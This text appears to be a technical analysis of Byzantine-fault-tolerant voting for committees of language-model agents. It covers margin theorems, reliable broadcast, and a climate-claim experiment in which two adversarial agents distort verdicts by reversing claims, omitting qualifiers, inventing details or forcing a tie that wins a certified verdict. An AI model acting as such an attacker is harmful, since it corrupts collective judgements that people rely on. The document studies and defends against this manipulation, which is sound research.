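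Tseng's *Voting in the presence of byzantine faults* (2017) studies voting without a trusted central counter and proves impossibility results for both synchronous and asynchronous systems. As Xu and colleagues state the result, no protocol can guarantee the honest plurality if there are at least two options and at least one possible Byzantine voter. Tseng therefore relaxed the requirement to two weaker voting properties, which are achievable and give outputs close to the honest plurality, though not necessarily the same.

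### How large an honest lead a plain count needs

Xu and colleagues kept the exact requirement and asked which honest splits allow a protocol to meet it. Let A be the number of honest votes for the most popular verdict, B the number for the second, and C the number for all others. The worst that f Byzantine agents can do is to vote for the second verdict, which then has B + f votes. The first verdict stays ahead exactly when

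A − B > f.

If f agents are Byzantine, then n = A + B + C + f. Substituting n − B − C − f for A gives the form in which Xu and colleagues state their bound:

n > 2f + 2B + C.

An honest vote for the runner-up counts twice in this condition because it takes one vote from the leader and adds one to the leader's closest rival. An honest vote for any other verdict counts once. For ten agents and f = 2, the condition becomes 2B + C < 6. An honest split of 5–2–1 meets it, but 5–3–0 and 4–2–2 do not, since each gives exactly 6.

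The two forms are equivalent only when exactly f agents are Byzantine. If all ten agents are honest and split 6–3–1, the gap of 3 is greater than f, but the second inequality would require at least twelve agents. The honest gap is therefore the better measure.

In the inequality, faults and honest disagreement count against the same limit. Xu and colleagues divide it by two and call (2B + C)/2 the vote dispersion tolerance, which together with f must fit within n/2. They also suggest that a node hesitating between two options could vote for a third, since such votes reduce the lead less. This might suit a group of vehicles choosing a route, but it is poor advice for a committee judging facts. Its agents are supposed to report their own verdicts, and if they vote tactically, the plurality may no longer reflect what they concluded.

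Their protocol for this case works in four phases and also requires n > 3f, so that the agents can agree at all:

1. One agent broadcasts the question, using a procedure that ensures every honest agent receives the same one.
2. Every agent broadcasts its vote.
3. Each agent proposes the verdict that leads among the votes it received.
4. An agent outputs a verdict once it has received proposals for it from at least n − f agents.

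A Byzantine agent may send different votes to different agents. But if the honest gap exceeds f, every honest agent sees the same leader, and the honest agents' proposals alone are enough to produce an output. Two verdicts cannot both collect n − f proposals, because any two groups of n − f agents share an honest agent, which proposes only one verdict.

### Why a smaller honest lead is not enough

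Xu and colleagues prove that no protocol can succeed when A − B ≤ f, assuming that an honest node never outputs a verdict that it sees tied or behind. They call this assumption integrity. It is a natural rule for counting votes, but the proof covers only protocols that follow it. A designer might hope to do better with a protocol that breaks ties by confidence or sometimes overrules the count after comparing rationales.

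Their more general claim, that voting validity is impossible without knowledge of the honest votes, also has a gap. They derive it from the impossibility of strong consensus, but strong consensus is possible for ten agents with f = 2 and three verdicts, since 10 is greater than 6. The derivation therefore does not apply to the climate committee.

A standard argument from distributed computing closes both gaps. Suppose agents 1 to 5 vote "support" and agents 6 to 10 vote "refute", and consider two possible situations.

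- Agents 9 and 10 are Byzantine. The honest agents split 5–3, and the correct output is "support".
- Agents 1 and 2 are Byzantine. The honest agents split 3–5, and the correct output is "refute".

If the Byzantine agents otherwise imitate honest ones, all ten agents send the same messages in both situations. The protocol must then return the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one. This holds however the protocol weighs votes, breaks ties or reads rationales.

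Constantinescu and colleagues prove a general version. Honest agents cannot distinguish a round in which everyone is honest from one in which some Byzantine agents follow the protocol but choose their own inputs. An output must therefore be valid for every group that might be the honest one. In a 5–5 vote with f = 2, neither verdict is the plurality in every possible group of eight, so neither is valid.

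The proof also covers protocols that use random numbers, since the argument applies separately to each possible sequence of random bits. If a protocol returns "support" on this record with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first situation and p in the second. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, and choosing the verdict with a fair coin minimizes the larger one.

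The same reasoning works for any honest gap d from 1 to f. Suppose d Byzantine agents vote for the runner-up, which produces a tie. In the mirror-image situation, the d Byzantine agents are among the other verdict's voters, and the honest lead is reversed. Any other Byzantine agents behave identically in both situations. A gap this small can occur in any committee large enough to reach exact agreement, except when f = 1, n is odd and there are only two verdicts. In that case, the honest votes cannot differ by exactly one when one agent is Byzantine, and a plain count is always right.

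The argument rules out a protocol that is right about both a split and its mirror image, but not one that is right about one of them. Suppose a protocol counts votes and breaks every tie in favor of "support". When "support" leads 5–3 among the honest agents, two Byzantine votes can at most force a tie, and "support" wins. When "refute" leads 5–3, they can force the same tie, and the protocol returns the wrong verdict. A fixed tie-break protects only one verdict, and an attacker who knows which one can pick claims where the honest majority favors the other.

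Civit and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a test for any validity rule, called the similarity condition. Roughly, sets of honest inputs that the agents might confuse must share an admissible output. Every solvable rule must meet a related condition in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*. Meeting that condition is also sufficient for solvability if agents can sign messages or if n > 3f. The honest plurality fails the similarity condition because of the 5–5 record.

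A protocol can satisfy a rule that requires the honest plurality only when its lead exceeds f and allows any output otherwise. If a verdict leads by more than f in some possible honest group, it also leads the full count, and only one verdict can lead the full count. A threshold of f is therefore necessary and sufficient for a protocol that treats the verdicts alike and always answers.

### What changes when the protocol may abort

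Constantinescu and colleagues mention intrusion tolerance as a way around the impossibility of strong consensus. It lets honest agents agree on a special symbol instead of a value, as long as they never agree on a value that came only from Byzantine agents. Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to the plurality with a "safety-guaranteed" protocol, which outputs either the honest plurality or nothing.

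The revised protocol differs from the earlier one in two steps. An agent proposes the leading verdict only if its margin is above f, and f + 1 proposals are now enough for an output. This lower threshold is safe because at least one of the f + 1 proposals comes from an honest agent, and by the margin theorem, an honest agent that saw a margin above f has identified the honest plurality.

Since Byzantine votes for the runner-up can still cut the margin by f, this protocol is certain to commit only if

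A − B > 2f, or equivalently n > 3f + 2B + C.

The equivalence again assumes exactly f Byzantine agents. For ten agents with f = 2, the condition is 2B + C < 4. An honest 5–2–1 split fails this condition, so it is no longer guaranteed to produce a verdict, although a plain count handles it correctly.

No protocol can safely commit on a margin of f or less, so a better protocol could not avoid these aborts. With eleven agents and f = 2, for example, a 6–5 count can result from either a 6–3 or a 4–5 split among the honest agents.

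The thresholds are easiest to compare with eight honest agents, two Byzantine agents and two possible verdicts. The table assumes that both Byzantine agents vote, and it lists every vote count they can produce. Each count gives the votes for the honest agents' leading verdict first.

| Honest split | Possible counts | Plain count | Margin above 2 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 6–4, 5–5, 4–6 | no honest plurality to return | always aborts |
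| 5–3 | 7–3, 6–4, 5–5 | can be wrong at 5–5 | commits only at 7–3 |
| 6–2 | 8–2, 7–3, 6–4 | always right | aborts at 6–4 |
| 7–1 | 9–1, 8–2, 7–3 | always right | always commits |
| 8–0 | 10–0, 9–1, 8–2 | always right | always commits |

When the honest votes split 5–3, no rule that always answers is safe for both verdicts. When they split 6–2, the verdict with the most votes is certain to be right, but the protocol cannot confirm this from the votes, because two faulty votes can make the total 6–4, which an honest 4–4 split could also have produced. A 7–1 split widens the honest gap from 4 to 6 and removes the ambiguity.

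A third verdict gives honest votes more ways to divide without a large enough margin. Eight honest votes can divide among three verdicts in ten ways, ignoring which verdict receives which count. A plain count is certain to be right in five of them: 8–0–0, 7–1–0, 6–2–0, 6–1–1 and 5–2–1. Only 8–0–0, 7–1–0 and 6–1–1 guarantee that a protocol with the margin check will commit.

Neither protocol has to wait for every vote. Xu and colleagues assume the worst about the outstanding votes, namely that they will all go to the runner-up. If an agent has so far received g votes for the leader and c votes for verdicts below second place, the final margin is certain to exceed f when

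g > (n − c + f)/2.

When c = 0, this is the size rule again, and each vote for a lower-placed verdict reduces the requirement by half a vote. A plain count needs only a positive margin, so its requirement does not include the f term.

In one example, ten votes for options 0 to 3 arrive in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 0, 1. A plain count can settle on option 0 after the seventh vote, when option 0 has five votes and needs more than 4.5. A protocol that requires a margin above 2 must wait until the ninth vote, when option 0 has six votes and needs more than five.

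### Why crashes are as damaging as lies

Xu and colleagues obtain the same bound, A − B > f, for machines that crash and machines that lie, although in ordinary agreement crashes are much less dangerous than lies.

The worst case is a crash after voting. Suppose eight agents never fail, and five of them vote "support" while three vote "refute". Two more agents sincerely vote "refute" and then crash, so the count is 5–5. Voting validity depends only on the votes of agents that do not fail, so the correct output is "support". The two sincere votes therefore distort the count exactly as two malicious ones would.

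The result therefore depends on excluding an agent's vote because the agent crashed after voting. This makes sense if the crash is a sign that the agent was already malfunctioning, but less sense if a language-model agent returned a considered verdict and then lost its network connection. A designer who wants to count that verdict can define the honest plurality over all agents that voted sincerely. Crashes after voting then do no harm as long as every agent received the votes. Crashes that prevent some votes from arriving, however, can remove up to f votes from the leader, which is why Mostéfaoui, Rajsbaum and Raynal also needed a lead of more than f.

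### How often independent voters leave a large enough gap

These theorems identify which splits are safe but not how common they are. To estimate how often safe splits occur, Xu and colleagues modeled ten honest voters who choose independently among five options with fixed probabilities. They compared four sets of probabilities and plotted the chance of an honest gap above f for different values of f. The chance falls as f rises, and the committee can tolerate fewer faults when votes are more dispersed.

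The paper measures dispersion by entropy, which is zero when every voter is certain to choose the same option and highest when all options are equally likely. Its four distributions have entropies of 7.9, 12.1, 21.6 and 23.2 bits for the ten voters together. The last is the maximum for five options, to within rounding, so those voters choose practically at random. For them, the paper's formula gives a probability of about 31% that the gap exceeds f when f = 1, 11% when f = 2 and 3% when f = 3.

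The paper also plots the entropy of the outcome, which measures uncertainty about whether the protocol succeeds. Entropy is low both when success is nearly certain and when failure is nearly certain, so it is harder to interpret and less useful than the probability of a sufficient gap.

The same kind of calculation works for the committee in the ladder above, which has eight honest agents, f = 2 and two verdicts. Suppose each honest agent independently chooses the likelier verdict with the probability in the first column.

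| Probability of the likelier verdict | Gap above 2: plain count certain to be right | Gap above 4: margin rule certain to commit |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 26% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 81% |

Even when each agent has an 80% chance of choosing the same verdict, two attackers could block the margin rule in half of all rounds. These figures all assume that agents vote independently. Agents that share a model and read the same evidence may agree far more often, or may split on the same difficult claims every time, so the table does not predict how a real committee would vote.

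### Always answering or never answering wrongly

A designer has to choose between risking a wrong verdict and risking no verdict. A plain count always produces a verdict, but attackers can sometimes make it the wrong one when the honest gap is f or less. The margin rule never commits the wrong verdict as long as there are at most f attackers, but they can stop it from committing whenever the gap is 2f or less. Attackers can therefore block more rounds under the margin rule than they could falsify under a plain count.

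The simple model gives an estimate of how much more harmful a wrong verdict must be than an abort for the margin rule to be worthwhile. This estimate uses the 80% row of the table and assumes that a coin flip settles ties and that the attackers always act as harmfully as they can. The honest agents have a gap of exactly 2 in about 16% of rounds. The attackers can turn each of these into a tie, and the coin flip gives the wrong verdict half the time, so a plain count is wrong in about 8% of rounds. The margin rule returns no wrong verdicts but aborts in about 50% of rounds. On these assumptions, the margin rule is better if a wrong verdict does more than about six times as much harm as an abort.

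A plain count may well be better for a committee that sorts routine reports for a person to check later. Six to one is a low ratio if the committee's verdict triggers an irreversible action. The margin rule also aborts less often without attackers, because only the honest votes determine the margin.

Xu and colleagues suggest that when a round produces no output, the nodes reconsider their preferences and vote again, so that the leading option's margin can grow. Attackers can block the new round in the same way if the honest nodes keep their votes, and if those votes change, the guarantee applies to the new votes rather than the original ones.

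Repetition also gives attackers some choice over the result. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so the honest split may vary from round to round. Attackers can block rounds in which a verdict they dislike has a modest lead and wait for one in which the honest votes favor the verdict they want. The protocol then commits the honest plurality of that round, as it is meant to, even if most rounds would have favored another verdict. Limiting the number of attempts in advance reduces this risk but leaves more questions unanswered.

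## Proofs for missing and inconsistent votes

The margin theorem assumes that every honest agent counts the same list of votes, and it covers only the honest agents whose votes are on that list. A committee has to build the list from messages, but a Byzantine agent can send different messages to different receivers, and the network can delay messages from honest agents. Reliable broadcast deals with the conflicting messages. The delays raise the threshold that the winner's lead must exceed from f to as much as 2f. The committee must also turn each agent's text into a label, and honest agents must assign the same label to the same text.

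### When agents receive different votes

An agent *equivocates* when it sends different votes to different receivers. Suppose it sends "support" to one receiver and "refute" to another. This raises the lead of "support" over "refute" by one in the first receiver's count and lowers it by one in the second's, so the two leads differ by 2. If f agents do this, the leads can differ by 2f.

Suppose eight honest agents split 4–4 and two Byzantine agents equivocate, so that one receiver counts 6–4 for "support" and another counts 6–4 for "refute". With a minimum margin of 1, the receivers would commit opposite verdicts. Requiring a margin above f prevents this as long as every honest vote has reached both receivers. The margin theorem then applies to each count separately, so any receiver that commits a verdict commits the honest plurality, which is the same for both.

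One honest agent may still commit while another does not. If the honest agents split 5–3, the two Byzantine agents can make one receiver count 7–3 and all the others 5–5. In the protocol of Xu and colleagues that outputs the honest plurality or nothing, only the first receiver then proposes "support". The Byzantine agents can send matching proposals to a single other agent, which then has the f + 1 = 3 proposals it needs and outputs "support". The remaining honest agents have one proposal each and output nothing. An honest gap above 2f rules this out.

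Different counts also interfere with certificates. If seven of the eight honest agents choose "support", one receiver may count 9–1 and another 7–3. Both reach the right verdict, but in Xu and Ounis's protocol they would sign different records, because even a certificate that covers only the verdict includes the vote count and margin.

Signatures make equivocation detectable, because two conflicting signed votes from one agent in one round prove that it is faulty. The committee can then discard its vote and lower f by one, but the receivers have to compare the votes they received before counting them. Xu and colleagues also consider radio networks, where equivocation is impossible because every neighbor hears the same transmission. In that setting, their protocol no longer needs n > 3f, only an honest gap above f.

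### How reliable broadcast works

The standard method for ordinary networks comes from Gabriel Bracha's *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocols* (1987). For each vote, it works as follows:

1. The sender sends its vote to every agent.
2. Each agent sends everyone an "echo" of the first vote it receives from that sender. An honest agent echoes only one vote per sender.
3. An agent sends everyone a "ready" message for a vote once more than (n + f)/2 agents have echoed it, or once f + 1 agents have sent "ready" for it.
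4. An agent accepts the vote once 2f + 1 agents have sent "ready" for it.

With n = 10 and f = 2, these thresholds are seven echoes, three ready messages and five ready messages.

No two honest agents can accept different votes from the same sender. Any two groups of seven agents share an honest member, and an honest agent echoes only once, so two different votes cannot both collect seven echoes. The first honest agent to send "ready" for a vote must have seen seven echoes, because three ready messages would include an earlier one from an honest agent. All honest ready messages therefore name the same vote.

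If one honest agent accepts a vote, every other honest agent eventually does too. The accepting agent has received five ready messages, at least three of them from honest agents, which sent them to everyone. Every honest agent therefore receives at least three ready messages and sends its own. Since there are at least eight honest agents, each one eventually receives the five ready messages it needs to accept the vote.

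An equivocating agent can therefore cast at most one vote. If it sends "support" to four honest agents and "refute" to the other four, each vote gets at most six echoes, even if both Byzantine agents echo it, so nobody accepts either. If it sends "support" to five, that vote can reach seven echoes. If it does, everyone accepts "support", including the three agents that were sent "refute".

Reliable broadcast does not determine when to stop collecting votes, so two agents that each stop after eight votes may hold different sets of eight. Xu and Ounis exclude this case by defining a successful round as one in which all honest agents have the same list of votes. If message delays have a known limit, the agents can wait that long before counting. Otherwise, they have to agree on the list itself.

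*Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) uses two components that could do this. The first is a broadcast channel that prevents honest agents from accepting different messages under the same label. It also lets an agent forward a message that another agent is missing, with proof that the message is genuine. The second is validated consensus, in which agents agree on a proposal that passes a public check. A committee could check that a proposed list contains at least n − f genuine votes. However, the chosen proposal need not come from an honest agent, so a Byzantine agent may be able to choose which honest votes to leave out.

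### How large the margin must be when votes are missing

When N of n votes arrive, up to n − N honest votes may be missing. Let H(w) be the number of all honest agents that chose w, and h(w) the number whose votes arrived. In the worst case, every missing vote is an honest vote for the rival v, so

H(w) − H(v) ≥ h(w) − h(v) − (n − N).

The proof of the margin theorem gives h(w) − h(v) ≥ m − f. Therefore

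H(w) − H(v) ≥ m − f − (n − N),

and the winner is certain to be the plurality among all honest agents if

m > f + (n − N).

When f votes are missing, the margin must exceed 2f. For n = 10 and f = 2, suppose eight votes arrive and split 5–2–1:

| | Winner | Runner-up | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered votes | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Delivered honest votes, if both Byzantine agents backed the winner | 3 | 2 | 1 |
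| Late honest votes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All honest votes | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The margin of 3 is above f, and the winner leads among the six honest agents whose votes arrived, but it loses among all eight.

A margin of m ≤ f + (n − N) is not enough when the winner has at least f votes. All f Byzantine votes could be for the winner while every missing vote is an honest vote for the runner-up, which would then be tied or ahead among the honest votes.

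The condition amounts to giving every missing vote to the runner-up and then applying the ordinary margin rule. With ten, nine and eight votes delivered, the counts 6–3–1, 6–2–1 and 6–1–1 all just pass, and in each case the worst honest total is 4–3–1. Xu and colleagues use the same calculation to decide when an agent can stop waiting for more votes, whereas here the missing votes may never arrive.

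The size rule holds unchanged when votes are missing, because its proof uses n instead of N. Seven delivered votes out of a possible ten therefore guarantee a majority of all honest agents.

Xu and Ounis define the honest plurality using only delivered votes. They argue that undelivered honest votes matter only if reliable broadcast fails to guarantee that a vote accepted by one honest agent reaches them all. But a vote can reach every agent after the count without violating that guarantee. Their theorem is still correct, but its conclusion applies only to the honest members whose votes were delivered in time, not to all the honest members of the committee.

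The difference may not matter much if delays are random, but it matters more if an attacker can slow particular agents or if agents that take longer to judge a claim tend to reach a different verdict.

### How large the honest lead must be when votes are missing

A committee also needs a larger honest gap when messages can arrive late. Delays can remove f votes from the honest leader while f Byzantine agents vote for the runner-up, so a plain count is certain to be right only if the honest gap is above 2f. When all votes arrive, a gap above f is enough.

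Cachin and colleagues reach the same limit for the problem of deciding which of two messages came first. Each agent in effect votes for the message it received first. Drawing on Fitzi and Garay's work on differential consensus, they state that no protocol can guarantee the right order if the honest votes for the two messages differ by less than 2f. At least 1/2 + f/(n − f) of the honest agents must therefore agree. For ten agents with f = 2, that is three-quarters, or a 6–2 split.

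A protocol that aborts unless the margin is safe needs an even larger honest gap, above 4f, to be certain to commit. The same delays and Byzantine votes reduce the visible margin by 2f, and the remaining margin must still exceed 2f.

The committee of ten cannot meet this condition for f = 2. Suppose all eight honest agents vote "support", two of those votes are late, and both Byzantine agents vote "refute". The count is 6–2, and its margin of 4 is not above 4. The protocol must abort because an honest 4–4 split could have produced the same count, with two Byzantine votes for "support" and two late honest votes for "refute". The protocol can guarantee a commit when the honest agents are unanimous only if n − f exceeds 4f, so the committee needs more than 5f members, or at least eleven for f = 2.

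A designer may not know whether messages will arrive on time. Constantinescu and colleagues study protocols that must work in either case, with one fault bound for a timely network and a lower or equal one for a slow network. With signatures, n must exceed the slow bound plus twice the timely bound. Ten agents could tolerate four faults in a timely network and one in a slow network, or three in both. Any non-trivial validity rule requires this inequality. The rule must also meet a version of the similarity condition that, for a slow network, allows for missing honest inputs.

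### What randomized protocols can guarantee

Because one possible crash is enough to defeat deterministic protocols when message delays have no limit, protocols for such networks make random choices. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, determined how strong a validity guarantee these protocols can give. They assume n = 3f + 1. Let a be the number of agents that the attacker actually corrupts, which is at most f. Their *qualitative validity* has two parts:

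- If the most common starting verdict belongs to at least 2f + 1 + a agents, the output must be some agent's starting verdict.
- Otherwise, the output must be some agent's starting verdict with probability at least 1 − a/(n − f).

The starting verdicts include those given to the corrupted agents. For ten agents with f = 3, the probability in the second part is 100% with no corrupted agents, about 86% with one, about 71% with two and about 57% with three.

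Goren and colleagues prove that no protocol that ensures agreement and ends with probability 1 can give a strictly stronger guarantee, meaning one that is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The theorem holds even if the attacker must choose its targets at the start and cannot observe the honest agents' internal states.

Suppose that in a committee of four with f = 1, each agent gives a different answer and one honest agent's messages are late. The protocol cannot wait for that agent, which might be Byzantine and silent, so it has to choose from the other three answers. It cannot return anything else, because that could be an answer nobody gave. If it returned one of the three with probability above 1/3, an attacker could control the agent that gave that answer and have it submit an invented one. The invented answer would then win with probability above 1/3, which qualitative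 validity forbids. Each of the three answers must therefore have a probability of exactly 1/3.

Goren and colleagues also give a protocol that achieves this guarantee. The agents first look for a widely shared value. If they find none, they broadcast their values, wait for n − f broadcasts to finish, and use shared randomness to pick one agent's broadcast. If that broadcast has finished, they output its value; otherwise they try again.

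The threshold in the first part of qualitative validity is a number of agents that share a verdict, while the derivation for missing votes uses a lead. In a committee of 3f + 1, if 2f + 1 + a agents start with the same verdict, at most f − a start with another. Even if all of the a corrupted agents come from the larger group, at least 2f + 1 honest agents remain in it, so the honest gap is at least f + a + 1. A plain count needs a gap above f + a, because it can miss f late votes and the a corrupted agents can all vote for the runner-up. With two verdicts, the thresholds are therefore the same. When a = f, both require a gap above 2f, which means that every honest agent must agree.

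The guarantees are quite different. Qualitative validity only requires the output to match some agent's starting verdict, so if "support", "refute" and "insufficient evidence" each have one backer, any of them is a valid output. Suppose ten honest agents split 6–4 in a committee designed for f = 3. The majority verdict is one agent short of the threshold of seven, so the protocol may use the random draw. If all ten broadcasts have finished, it then returns the minority verdict 40% of the time. This satisfies the best guarantee available but would be a poor way to judge scientific claims.

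### Reading the same label from the same text

The committee must convert each agent's text into a label before it can count the vote. Suppose an honest agent writes that the evidence mostly supports a claim but is too thin to settle it. If each receiver uses its own language model to classify this answer, one may record "support" and another "insufficient evidence". The lead of "support" over "insufficient evidence" then differs by 2 between their counts, just as if the agent had sent them different votes, and the fault bound does not account for this.

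Xu and Ounis avoid the problem by giving every submission a separate verdict field. Software converts the field to lowercase and removes surrounding spaces. It also sorts the evidence identifiers, rounds the confidence score to two decimal places and rejects submissions with missing fields. Agents that run the same software therefore either all read the same label from a submission or all reject it.

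The label may not match the explanation. In one of Xu and Ounis's test attacks, the verdict field contained "refute", but the rationale was that the evidence supported the claim. Under the margin theorem, this counts as a vote for "refute".

### Why a summary of the reasoning is harder to certify

Before signing a result, agents compute its *hash*, a short code that changes completely if any part of the input changes. A certificate needs 2f + 1 signatures on the same hash. For a verdict alone, the input is the label, a few whole numbers and the protocol's settings. Honest agents with the same list of votes get the same values.

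When the protocol also certifies a summary of the reasoning, the input includes hundreds of decimal numbers derived from the encoder's output. Xu and Ounis encoded the same texts again with the same encoder, and individual numbers differed from the stored ones by up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. This difference is negligible when comparing meanings, but it can change the hash. They say in one place that the second run used a different computing environment, and in another that the check covered only one machine and one set of software libraries. The check therefore gives little indication of how much the numbers would differ across hardware.

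The protocol rounds each number to the nearest millionth before hashing, but nearly equal numbers can still round to different values. For example, 0.12345649 rounds to 0.123456 and 0.12345651 to 0.123457, although they differ by only 2 × 10⁻⁸. Xu and Ounis estimate the chance that two agents obtain the same hash by assuming an average difference of 10⁻⁸ in each of 768 numbers and treating the numbers as independent, which gives about 1 in 2,000. Elsewhere they give the encoder's output as 512 numbers, which would make the chance about 1 in 170.

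Rounding to the nearest ten-thousandth raises the estimate to about 93%. Rounding to the nearest hundredth gives about 97%, even with an average difference of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. But rounding to the nearest hundredth can also shift the summary by up to 8 degrees, about a fifth of the angle the protocol allows within a core. The chance of obtaining a certificate for the committee of ten could be lower than these estimates, because it needs five matching signatures rather than two.

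These differences cannot change the verdict, because the protocol determines the winner and the margin from the labels alone. If it checks the margin on both routes to a commit, any verdict it commits has the same guarantee as before. But the agents may sign different hashes, or disagree about whether the submissions are similar enough to form a core. If too few signatures match, the protocol aborts without trying to certify the verdict on its own, so a sound verdict can be lost. Having agents sign the verdict separately would prevent this.

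None of Xu and Ounis's 6,000 test records ended for lack of signatures. But those tests used one stored set of encoder outputs, so the signers had no opportunity to disagree.

Xu and Ounis propose replacing the encoder with a comparison of the words that the submissions share, which gives identical results on every machine. For the certified summary, exact methods of this kind worked less well than the encoder in one test, where an auditor had to use only the committee's record to distinguish faithful accounts of the committee's reasoning from altered ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the encoder's summary scored 0.741 and the best word-based summary scored 0.642. A plain hash of the texts was also exact, but it scored 0.5 because it cannot show whether a reworded account has the same meaning.

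## Recorded votes from language-model committees: how often the margin is met

A rule that requires a lead of more than f votes is useful only if committees often produce such a lead. The most direct evidence comes from the votes Xu and Ounis recorded from the climate committee, which had ten agents and f = 2. The winner led by at least three votes in 72% of rounds when the attackers voted without seeing the honest votes, and in 64% when they had read them first. The winner also matched the honest plurality in almost every round with a smaller lead, but the data on those rounds are limited and the attackers were not very good.

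### The test committee

The fifty claims come from Climate-FEVER, a public dataset of statements about the climate, each with passages of evidence. The eight honest agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, so Xu and Ounis wrote five different prompts to add some variety. Each prompt gave one instruction: focus on the evidence, be skeptical, be concise, pay attention to uncertainty, or answer as a specialist.

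The two attackers could reverse the claim's meaning, leave out qualifying evidence, present a correlation as a cause, or invent specific details. Each of these four attacks ran in a static mode and in a rushing mode, where the attackers could read the honest submissions first. Both modes used the same 400 honest submissions, so any difference between the modes comes from the attackers.

Xu and Ounis stored all the submissions and then applied each decision rule to the same stored votes. *Mismatch* below means a committed verdict that differs from the honest plurality, with ties among honest members broken by the protocol's fixed order. All rates are shares of the fifty rounds, including aborted ones, so one round counts for 0.02.

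### How a tie became a certified verdict

The protocol's only mismatch was in the 5–5 round, where two static attackers and three honest agents voted "support" and five others voted "insufficient evidence". The tie-break selected "support", which had exactly the 2f + 1 = 5 votes that the protocol requires. All five submissions also passed the test of reasoning, so the core had five members. A certificate needs five signatures, so every member had to sign, including both attackers.

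None of these steps checked the lead. The round would have aborted if either attacker had withheld its signature. The dataset's label for the claim was "insufficient evidence", so the published verdict was also wrong by that standard.

The tie in this round was luck, because static attackers cannot see how the honest agents have split, although Xu and Ounis describe the two attackers as engineering it. The example does show how few votes the attack needs. Against an honest lead of two, an attacker needs three votes to put its verdict in front, but only two to draw level and let the tie-break decide in its favour.

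The protocol checked the margin only on its fallback route. The unchecked main route produced a commit in 74% of rounds with static attackers and 72% with rushing ones. The repair adds four lines of code just after the tests on the core. If the lead is below the minimum, the main route fails and the protocol records the reason. The fallback applies the same minimum, so a tie now ends in an abort. With a minimum of 1, the only commit the repair removed on the fifty claims was the bad one.

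The bad round was probably one of three ties. Xu and Ounis also ran a certified majority vote that ignored the agents' reasoning. With static attackers, the version without a minimum lead committed in 47 rounds, with three mismatches, and the version that required a lead of 1 committed in 44, with none. The three extra commits look like 5–5 votes that the fixed order decided against the honest plurality. The original protocol committed only one of them, presumably because the submissions in the other two were too dissimilar to form a core. Comparing the agents' reasoning thus seems to have blocked two of the three captures, which is too weak a result to justify relying on it.

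### What each minimum margin costs

Xu and Ounis then recounted the votes with the same minimum margin on both routes:

| Minimum margin | Commits, static | Commits, rushing | Mismatched rounds, static | Mismatched rounds, rushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original protocol) | 0.90 (45 rounds) | 0.92 (46 rounds) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 (44 rounds) | 0.92 (46 rounds) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 (43 rounds) | 0.84 (42 rounds) | 0 | 0 |
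| 3 (f + 1) | 0.72 (36 rounds) | 0.64 (32 rounds) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the main route had no minimum and the fallback required a lead of 1.

The differences between rows give the distribution of leads. With static attackers, one round had a lead of 1, seven had a lead of 2, and 36 had a lead of 3 or more. With rushing attackers, the counts were four, ten and 32. Most of the rounds that the strict rule gave up were one vote short of the threshold.

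The zeros in the last row follow from the margin theorem, because 3 is greater than f. Any models would have produced them, as long as the software was correct and there were at most two attackers. The zeros in the second row are observations, but the theorem already covers 36 of the 44 static commits and 32 of the 46 rushing ones. Only the other eight static rounds and fourteen rushing rounds had leads of 1 or 2, which the theorem doesn't cover. The verdict matched the honest plurality in all of these rounds, so raising the minimum from 1 to 3 discarded eight matching verdicts under the static attack and fourteen under the rushing attack.

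The size rule, which guarantees an honest majority, reduces commits more. Xu and Ounis tested a stricter form that required at least seven agents to share a verdict and reason similarly. The commit rate on the main route then fell from 0.74 to 0.34 with static attackers and from 0.72 to 0.28 with rushing ones.

A size rule that counted only votes would have committed more often, in at least 40% of rounds, because the honest agents were unanimous on 40% of the claims and eight honest votes always pass a threshold of seven. It could not have committed in more than 72% of rounds with static attackers or 64% with rushing ones, because a group of seven always has a margin above 2. Only 34% of rounds passed the stricter test, so at least three unanimous rounds must have failed it because the agents gave different reasons for the same verdict.

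The eight honest agents seem to have agreed completely on many claims and divided quite evenly on others. If they had voted independently, each picking the leading verdict with the same probability on every claim, unanimity on 40% of claims would imply a probability of about 89%. At least seven of the eight would then agree in about 79% of rounds, and a 7–1 split is enough for a margin above 2 whatever the attackers do. The committee reached that margin in only 64% of rounds with rushing attackers. Fifty claims are too few to be confident of this pattern, since the exact 95% interval around 64% runs from 49% to 77%, and the 40% is itself an estimate.

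Xu and Ounis also measured how well the margin predicts whether a verdict matches the honest plurality. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching round has a larger margin than a randomly chosen mismatch, with equal margins counted as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The margin's AUROC was 0.730 with static attackers and 0.630 with rushing ones, which suggests it is a mediocre predictor.

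Those scores are hard to reconcile with the table. 36 of the fifty static rounds had a margin of 3 or more, which rules out a mismatch. Even with a single mismatch among the other fourteen, the AUROC over all fifty rounds would be at least 36/49, or about 0.735. The same calculation for rushing attackers gives at least 32/49, or about 0.653. The published scores must therefore come from a different set of rounds or use a different definition of a match. AUROC is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold, because it averages over all margins and a designer needs to know how often rounds at each margin go wrong.

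### What better attackers could have done

The mismatch rates depend on how well the attackers chose their votes, and the rushing attackers chose badly. They faced the same honest votes as the static attackers and could read them, yet they seem to have forced only one 5–5 tie where the static attackers forced three. A competent rushing attacker would have forced all three. Xu and Ounis's attackers always aimed for a verdict other than the honest plurality, but apparently they did not always choose the rival that two extra votes could help most.

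We can still use the recorded votes to bound what perfect attackers could have achieved. Xu and Ounis report that, for the certified vote with a minimum lead of 1 against rushing attackers, the average share of attackers in the winning group was zero, so all 46 winning groups were entirely honest. Each group had at least five members, so at least five of the eight honest agents, a majority, agreed on 46 of the fifty claims.

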